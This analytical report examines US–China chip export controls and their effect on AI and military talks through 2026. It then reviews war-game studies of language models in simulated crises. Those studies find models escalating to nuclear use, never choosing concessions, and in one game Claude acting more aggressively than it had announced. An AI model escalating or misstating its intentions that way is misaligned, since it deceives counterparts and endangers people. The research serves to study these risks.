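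| April 2025 | China controls seven rare earths during the tariff war | Naval and air officers hold maritime talks in Shanghai the same week | No | No; the AI talks had already lapsed |
| September–October 2025 | US extends its export blacklist to subsidiaries; China then broadens its rare-earth controls | Trump and Xi meet in Busan three weeks later | Trump threatened not to meet Xi | No |
| December 2025 | US allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | Trump says he told Xi beforehand; they next meet in May 2026 | Trump said Xi had responded positively | No |
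| June 2026 | US moves to close chip "loopholes" | Falls between the May and September summits | No | No |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote computing and chip exports to five countries | Shenzhen summit and maritime talks in the same week | Beijing said the rule ran counter to the leaders' understandings | No announced cut; the AI round is unconfirmed |

Trump made the only threat to call off a meeting because of technology restrictions. On 10 October 2025, the day after China broadened its rare-earth controls, he wrote that there seemed to be no reason to see Xi, but they met 20 days later.

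Disputes over Taiwan have disrupted the talks far more often than technology restrictions have. Since 2008, Beijing has suspended or refused military contact over Taiwan four times. In July 2024, it also halted talks with Washington on arms control and non-proliferation because of US arms sales to the island. It has not announced any such break over chips. Washington has sold Taiwan weapons far more often than Beijing has broken off contact, so arms sales only sometimes lead to a break.

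Beijing may react differently to chip restrictions than to Taiwan arms sales because it can answer chip restrictions in kind. It imposed its December 2024 mineral ban one day after a round of American controls. It has no equivalent response to an arms sale to Taiwan, and cutting military contact is one of the few responses that directly affects the Pentagon. If this is right, the talks survived the chip disputes because Beijing had a better way to retaliate, and they might fare worse once the United States finds other mineral suppliers.

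That could take a long time. The US government estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026).

### The chip rule of November 2026

By 2026 Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could rent time on them in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026).

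BIS filed a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on 16 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 760 H200 chips. Chips already abroad can fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese customer.

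Exporters also need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though American companies there are exempt. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese AI companies have 90 days to obtain licences, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Chinese companies may still rent capacity inside the United States and use foreign data centres for content recommendation systems.

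Beijing reacted more sharply in November than it had in June. In June, its commerce ministry urged Washington to correct its "wrong practices" (Xinhua, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply*, 2026). In November, the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way", but also asked it to return to consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

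A week later Beijing passed up an easy chance to retaliate. Its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports would have lapsed on 27 November. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that on the 24th the commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 but kept a separate ban on exports to American military users. Shortly afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. The farm talks in Beijing and the maritime talks in Shanghai went ahead.

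Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, explained China's restraint by saying that American agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing was showing "some patience" while Washington made up its mind. He added that China might still act. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, which quotes him, also notes that Xi faces a leadership congress in 2027 and so has reason to want a quiet year with Washington. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by NDTV, thinks Beijing sees the curbs as the work of a divided administration. That would give Beijing a reason to protect its relationship with the president.

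### Whether restrictions poison the talks

Over the last four years, during successive rounds of chip controls, the US and Chinese governments restored military contact, agreed to the Lima pledge and promised to set up an AI incident channel. This record contradicts an August 2026 opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which argued that American containment leaves "no room whatsoever for cooperation".

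A more modest version of the claim is plausible, in which restrictions dominate the talks without ending them, as export controls did in Geneva. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Chinese officials "more than anything else right now other than maybe Taiwan". He Lifeng handles both the trade dispute and the AI talks, so the person dealing with every new restriction would also have to agree what counts as an AI incident. The two sides would then still meet but settle nothing.

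The missing November round is the most likely case of a more serious disruption. If Beijing had postponed it in protest, it would probably have said so, because an unannounced protest puts no pressure on anyone. But Beijing has never explained why the regional commanders' talks stopped in the autumn of 2024, so its silence is only weak evidence against a protest. The channel was also unfinished before BIS issued the rule, so the rule can't explain the whole delay.

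### Whether pressure brings Beijing to the table

The opposite claim is that Beijing talks when it is behind. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would want limits on AI because it would ignore them while the United States obeyed, and because it trails in models and hardware and so gains if everyone else slows down. They conclude that Washington should refuse, but a supporter of talks could use the second reason to argue that export controls keep Beijing interested by preserving the American lead.

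China's more senior delegation in New York in 2026 gives this view some support. But China was also behind in 2024, under much the same controls, when its delegates in Geneva showed little interest in safety. The bigger change was in Washington, which returned to the dialogue after the alarm over Mythos. The argument also applies much better to limits on AI development than to an incident channel, which slows neither country down and so doesn't help the one that is behind catch up.

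The clearest case of pressure producing talks is China's use of mineral controls against the United States. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent in 2025, according to Africanews, and The Straits Times reports that the mineral controls then helped push Washington to back down. The talks that followed were about trade.

Charlie Andrade, an American student, argues in the prize essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) that pressure might work better if Washington asked for less. Andrade draws on the political scientist William Norris, who holds that economic pressure succeeds when the target needs the goods more than the sender needs the sale, cannot easily buy them elsewhere, and can accept the sender's demands. Chip controls do not meet the last condition, because Beijing will not accept permanent inferiority in a technology it considers vital.

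A request to report AI accidents would easily pass that test. But Washington has never publicly offered to ease a chip control in return for such reporting, so nobody knows whether Beijing would accept the trade.

### Technology limits in exchange for calm

Washington has openly traded technology restrictions in deals with China, which is some evidence for the charge that it has been too restrained on chips. Three months before the Busan summit, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that renewed sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, were part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. After the summit, the White House announced that it would suspend for one year the rule extending its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and China suspended the rare-earth controls it had announced that October.

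Whether Washington also promised to issue no new restrictions is disputed. A Bloomberg report in The Business Times describes a "tacit understanding" in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. Neither government has published such a promise, but both behaved in November as if one existed. Beijing said the new rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. Washington presented the rule as closing loopholes, as a government would if it had agreed to add no new restrictions.

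BIS goes further, claiming that its 2023 rule already banned these rentals. This is hard to accept because, as WilmerHale notes, BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and had backed a bill that would have given it the power to regulate remote access. The licence requirement for the five countries is also plainly new. If Washington did make a promise, Beijing has a good case that Washington broke it.

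Washington had a grievance too. Ten days before BIS filed the rule, Scott Bessent and Jamieson Greer complained to He Lifeng that fewer rare-earth magnets were arriving than expected. No official has said that the rule was a response to that complaint.

Bresnick (2026) warns in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that in this exchange the administration may be sacrificing long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. Trump's supporters say selling China good chips keeps it dependent on American technology. Bresnick answers that China will build its own industry whatever Washington does, because it knows the United States could cut it off at any time. Bresnick therefore expects relaxing the controls to speed up Chinese AI without slowing Chinese chipmaking.

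Bresnick also points to PLA purchasing documents that request deepfake tools and AI that helps commanders make decisions. He thinks this combination could lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation. Chips that Washington sells to keep the relationship calm might then increase the danger that a hotline is supposed to contain. Bresnick concedes that smugglers get round the controls and that many military uses of AI, such as recognising targets in images, don't need the best chips.

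Bresnick's main example, the H200, does not work well as a case of a concession made to keep relations calm, because Beijing has hardly taken it up. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the chip, which is far more capable than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. By June 2026, Bresnick reports, Beijing had not approved the imports. In November, according to Mint, Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders, which he attributed to China's efforts to develop competing chips, and said he expected no change in the policy.

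The November rule also suggests that Washington does not always give way, since the administration tightened its China policy in the same week that it was holding back elsewhere. On the day BIS filed the rule, reporters asked Trump about divisions in his administration over China, and he replied that you don't want to "insult China just before you get there". Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* relays American media reports that he had put off tougher chip limits. He also suggested that Nvidia might sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, and he lobbied the company to bring back Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls, who had resigned as chief executive that month.

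In every exchange that either government has acknowledged, China's concessions were on minerals, and the terms did not include hotlines, encounter rules or the AI channel. A critic could reply that the guardrails came out of summits that might not have happened without the truce. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, quoted by CNA, makes the converse point that the truce would not have been extended without the talks. Either way, Washington seems to have made concessions to get minerals and received guardrails as a by-product, which is a much weaker charge than that it traded chips for guardrails.

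### Why the dates settle little

The timelines contain ten episodes and no confirmed cut to the talks, so they can't show how much pressure the talks would survive. In 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026, a technology measure came less than six weeks before the two presidents met. This timing is weak evidence that pressure led to the meetings, because all four took place around the annual G20 or APEC summits, whose hosts set the dates long before anyone drafted the restrictions.

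The presidents met so often in 2026 that any restriction issued between the Beijing summit in May and the Miami summit in December would have fallen within ten weeks of a meeting. Its timing would have looked significant even if the date had been chosen at random.

Summits also influence when governments impose restrictions. Officials may wait until a meeting is over, as they perhaps did in 2024, when Washington widened its chip controls two weeks after the Lima summit. Washington issued the November 2026 rule without regard to the summit calendar, apparently for domestic reasons. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Huang had resigned over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, told Global Times that domestic political pressure and "departmental power struggles" were driving American policy. If domestic politics did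 drive the rule, it reveals little about how Washington weighs chip controls against talks.

China's timing is just as hard to interpret. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks Beijing probably planned the minerals extension before Huang's return on 23 November, but may have announced it several days early to send Trump a message. Hindustan Times found no evidence connecting the two.

Any of these readings could be wrong if the two governments bargained in private. If Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that officials would enforce the new rule lightly, for example, the minerals extension five days later would have been China's side of a trade, though from outside it would look like patience. The rule's effect depends heavily on enforcement, and outsiders may not learn for months how many licences BIS has granted.

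### What to watch after January 2027

Several deadlines fall close together. The trade truce ends on 10 January, public comments on the chip rule close on the 19th, and China's suspension of its minerals ban runs out on the 27th. Data centres serving Chinese companies need their licences by about mid-February. Washington has also announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China, and the Chinese commerce ministry replied that it reserved the right to respond.

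If the truce lapses, Beijing will have 17 days to decide about the minerals. Policies on tariffs, chips and minerals would all be changing at once, so it would be hard to attribute a cancelled meeting that month to any one of them.

A technology decision later in 2027, well away from a summit or a quarrel over Taiwan, would be more informative. The competing claims make different predictions about it:

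| Claim | After Washington tightens a control | After Washington eases a control |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions poison the talks | Beijing postpones AI or military meetings, or fills them with complaints about chips | The talks resume and settle details such as staffing |
| Pressure brings Beijing to the table | Beijing offers more on AI safety without getting relief | Beijing loses interest |
| Washington trades technology limits for calm | Minerals slow down, and perhaps contact does too | Minerals or new guardrails arrive soon afterwards, with other planned controls on hold |
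| The talks run separately | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

Easing restrictions would test the first two claims better than tightening them. Tightening could lead to a tense meeting under either claim, since Beijing might attend because it is worried and still complain about chips. But if Washington licensed Blackwell chips and Beijing then let the AI Dialogue stall, it would be hard to argue that restrictions had been the obstacle. If Beijing instead named the office that will answer the AI channel and agreed to a test message, the case for pressure would be weaker.

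To show that Washington trades technology limits for guardrails specifically, critics would need an example in which minerals were not part of the exchange. The military memorandum is still unsigned. If Washington withdrew a planned chip control and the two militaries signed the memorandum within weeks, while mineral shipments stayed the same, critics would have their first good evidence.

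## What simulated crises show about AI and human control

Pledges of human control assume that AI makes crises more dangerous and that involving a person in the decision makes them safer. Researchers have tested both assumptions in war games and experiments. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have often escalated simulated crises, but the game's rules seem to matter as much as the model. People reject most of a machine's wrong advice when they can check it themselves. Nobody appears to have published a test of an AI guardrail, whether a warning channel or a human-control pledge.

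### How the games work

In a typical game, a language model reads a description of a crisis and picks a government's next move. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put one model in charge of eight invented countries at once. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models play each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models to advise on one decision at a time, as a staff officer might. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) set its game in a US–China crisis and had human experts play it too.

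| Study | Crisis | Models | Size | Measure of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Invented countries, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training | 10 runs of 14 simulated days for each model and starting point | A score for each action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike |
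| Lamparth and colleagues | The United States and China near the Taiwan Strait in a fictional 2026 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 80 simulated games for each set-up; 214 human experts in 48 teams | Which of 21 actions each team chose |
| Payne | Two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | Position on a 30-step ladder from surrender to nuclear war |
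| Jensen and colleagues | 151 general nuclear scenarios, with the United States, China or another state deciding | Eight American and Chinese models | About 380,000 answers, with each question asked five times | Share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike |

### When models escalate

In the games run by Rivera and colleagues, all five models escalated at the start, even when no country had attacked another. None moved significantly back towards peace over the 14 days. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26.

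The four models that developers had trained with human feedback rarely launched nuclear strikes. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none, and strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's actions. The version of GPT-4 without that training launched them in 7 per cent of its actions. Safety training therefore seems to prevent many of the worst choices, but Rivera and colleagues warn that users can undo it fairly easily.

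The newer models were no less prone to escalate in Payne's games, though he gave them more dangerous crises. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The ladder included eight concessions, from a token gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

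GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A model that is losing when a deadline arrives has nothing to gain from waiting, so it risks little by making a drastic move. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is consistent with the argument for a channel that gives leaders more time.

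In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

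League and Dawson also let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and they ran each version only a few times. So they can't tell whether the goals or the format made the difference. Their result is still a reason to doubt that escalation is a fixed trait of the models.

If goals matter this much, a pledge of human control over the final decision addresses only part of the danger. An officer may approve or reject each recommendation, but whoever wrote the model's instructions has influenced which recommendations the officer sees. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said whether human control extends to those instructions.

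### An AI accident near Taiwan

The crisis that Lamparth and colleagues designed comes closest to the kind of incident that an incident channel is meant to handle. Players advised the US president as many small Chinese militia boats gathered near a US aircraft carrier group. They first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon to protect the ships. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Finally, the players chose how to respond to China, which was either escalating or trying to preserve the status quo.

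Before the accident, the researchers told some human teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not. They also varied how well the crew had trained with it. Neither difference had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations. This is some evidence against the idea that experienced people will restrain an unreliable machine, although 48 teams may be too few to reveal a modest effect.

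China's behaviour after the accident did affect what the human teams recommended, which suggests that a prompt sign of restraint from Beijing could help contain such an accident. But the players knew that their own weapon had malfunctioned, so the game did not test whether Beijing would believe an American explanation.

The models recommended holding fire unless fired upon more often than the humans did, so they weren't simply more aggressive. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the humans to let the AI weapon handle targeting. The more advanced models resembled the humans less. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on nine.

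After the accident, 65 per cent of the human teams that had started cautiously chose aggressive actions, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that people show more restraint than the models.

The models also simulated groups of advisers poorly. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate, and describing them all as pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their recommendations. A leader who relied on such a system could mistake its agreement for the considered view of several people.

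### Advice that changes when the question is repeated

Governments are more likely to consult a language model than to let it command forces. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the American company Scale AI, found that models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers about escalation, and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

The same model often gave different advice when the researchers repeated a question. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, some answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike and others did not. DeepSeek's answers split this way most often, for 42 per cent of questions, and Gemini's least often, for 13 per cent.

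An official who asks a model a question only once would not see how its answers vary. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and five offices each ask it the same question separately, the chance that at least one receives that recommendation is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. An office that receives it may present it as the result of careful analysis.

The models' advice also depended on which country was deciding. Across the eight models, 31 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when North Korea was deciding, compared with 10 per cent when the United States was. China's share was just below Britain's. Jensen and colleagues don't call these differences bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Some answers on China's behalf cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

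Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* warned that Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek, showed escalatory tendencies, and urged the two leaders to discuss common tests. The August benchmark only partly supports that warning. Two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, chose nuclear options most often, but a third, ERNIE, chose them least often. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave.

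Shared tests would still be useful, but they could not guarantee safe behaviour. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory decisions. League and Dawson add that a government gains an advantage by understanding the models its adversary uses. Beijing could therefore see a proposal for shared tests as an attempt to learn how Chinese systems would behave in a war.

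### Whether people catch the mistakes

One reason to keep a person in the decision is human judgment. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders in a crisis often have to put themselves in their opponents' place, understand non-material costs, or slow events down until people are calmer. Keeping a person in the decision won't add that judgment if commanders come to rely on whatever the AI recommends, as Kitsch Liao fears.

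In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including 1,000 people in Chinese cities. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

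Participants changed 23 per cent of the answers on which they received advice. Harder rounds gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, and in those rounds they changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. Time pressure may increase deference, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the poorer view. People with a moderate knowledge of AI changed their answers more often than those who knew very little.

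Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 young people with some university education from the earlier survey. In rounds where the AI was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

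Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the civilians.

A human-control pledge might cover a targeting campaign in which an officer reviews 600 proposed targets, 30 of them wrong. At the cadets' rate, the officer would approve two or three of the wrong targets, and at the civilians' rate five or six. The real figure could be higher because the participants committed to their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who sees the software's choice first has no independent judgment to compare it with. Requiring officers to record their own view first might therefore prevent more of these errors than requiring their signature.

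The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had undergone extensive testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference. Trusting a tested system is sensible if the testing was good, but if commanders overstate its reliability, even a well-trained officer may follow its bad advice.

People can also make mistakes by ignoring a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The attack would have satisfied any pledge to keep humans in control, because a person made the decision.

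Their experiment is weaker evidence about this kind of error than it seems. They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But that figure probably includes people who kept their first answer because it already agreed with the advice, since the calculation covers about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice. For the civilians, 702 people × 5 easier rounds × 4 of 9 conditions gives about 1,560 rounds, and the paper's count is 1,592.

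### What nobody has tested

AI is already speeding up military decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that, in the 2026 war against Iran, an American system called Maven helped deliver targeting information to commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

In 2020 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a war game with human players in which China confronted the United States and its allies and both sides had autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the speed of those systems had led to inadvertent escalation. One war game can't show how often this would happen, and this one did not compare play with and without an emergency channel.

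In Payne's game with language models, the software occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and only that player knew the change was accidental. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated GPT-5.2's move to all-out war. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a very severe nuclear action both times, so the accidents worsened crises that were nearly out of control.

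The players in that game communicated by announcing their intentions every turn, but their actions matched their announcements only about 70 per cent of the time. Claude's announcements were reliable while the stakes were low, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. The opponent also had no independent way to check an announcement, whereas the Soviet Union could check the hotline messages that did the most good in 1967.

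Payne's results can't show whether communication helped, because every game allowed announcements. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) is better designed to test this, because it compares a version in which models can communicate with a baseline. It also examines how the models use messages to create informal rules. But it doesn't aim to show that models behave like human decision-makers, so even a large effect would be a poor guide to how officials would use a real channel.

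The published experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence about guardrails. They give reason to worry about unstable machine advice, and they suggest that training helps people resist it. They don't show that a channel between Washington and Beijing would reduce escalation, or that a pledge would change how officers use AI.

### Why the results may not carry over

Players in a war game put no lives at risk and don't have to face voters or a Party congress afterwards. League and Dawson note that games also push players to act, whereas real governments often wait. AI models have even less at stake than human players. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there is no real case against which to check how either humans or models play.

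Running a game a thousand times with one model gives a precise picture of that model, but it can't reveal a bias that is present in every run. Long games also make causes hard to separate, because each move depends on earlier ones. *The Prompt War* (2025) instead describes an experiment that gave a model single decisions about military intervention, varied the circumstances, and repeated each version 100 times. This shows more clearly what influences a decision, but it leaves out the exchange of moves that makes a crisis dangerous.

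Lists of options can distort the results too. Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed choices in a small sample of questions. On arms control, they did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation. The original list had offered only cooperation or refusal, which left out the conditional bargains that diplomats usually seek. Escalation scores can also miss legal and moral harm, so *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) added measures of both to the approach that Rivera and colleagues had used.

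Chinese decision-makers are almost entirely missing from these studies. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their experts leaned towards an American perspective. A December 2023 game at George Mason University in Virginia gave a human team and an AI team the same Taiwan Strait crisis, but the National Security Institute's own staff played China, according to the institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). The Chinese participants who identified aircraft were ordinary urban adults, not officers.

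The absence of Chinese players matters because people from the two countries can read the same move in opposite ways. In the closed-door simulation of the 2010s, Chinese players interpreted an American carrier's withdrawal as preparation for an attack. American players standing in for China might not have made that mistake.

AI could stand in for absent Chinese participants, but someone would have to judge how well it played them. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic conflict game in which AI played Russia, partly to see whether specialists would find its behaviour realistic. A model playing China could seem realistic to American specialists and still share their misconceptions.

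Militaries can adapt models with secret data and instructions, so the advice their officers receive may differ from the advice models gave in these studies. The Pentagon and the PLA may also have tested a crisis channel in their own war games, but neither publishes the results of its classified games.
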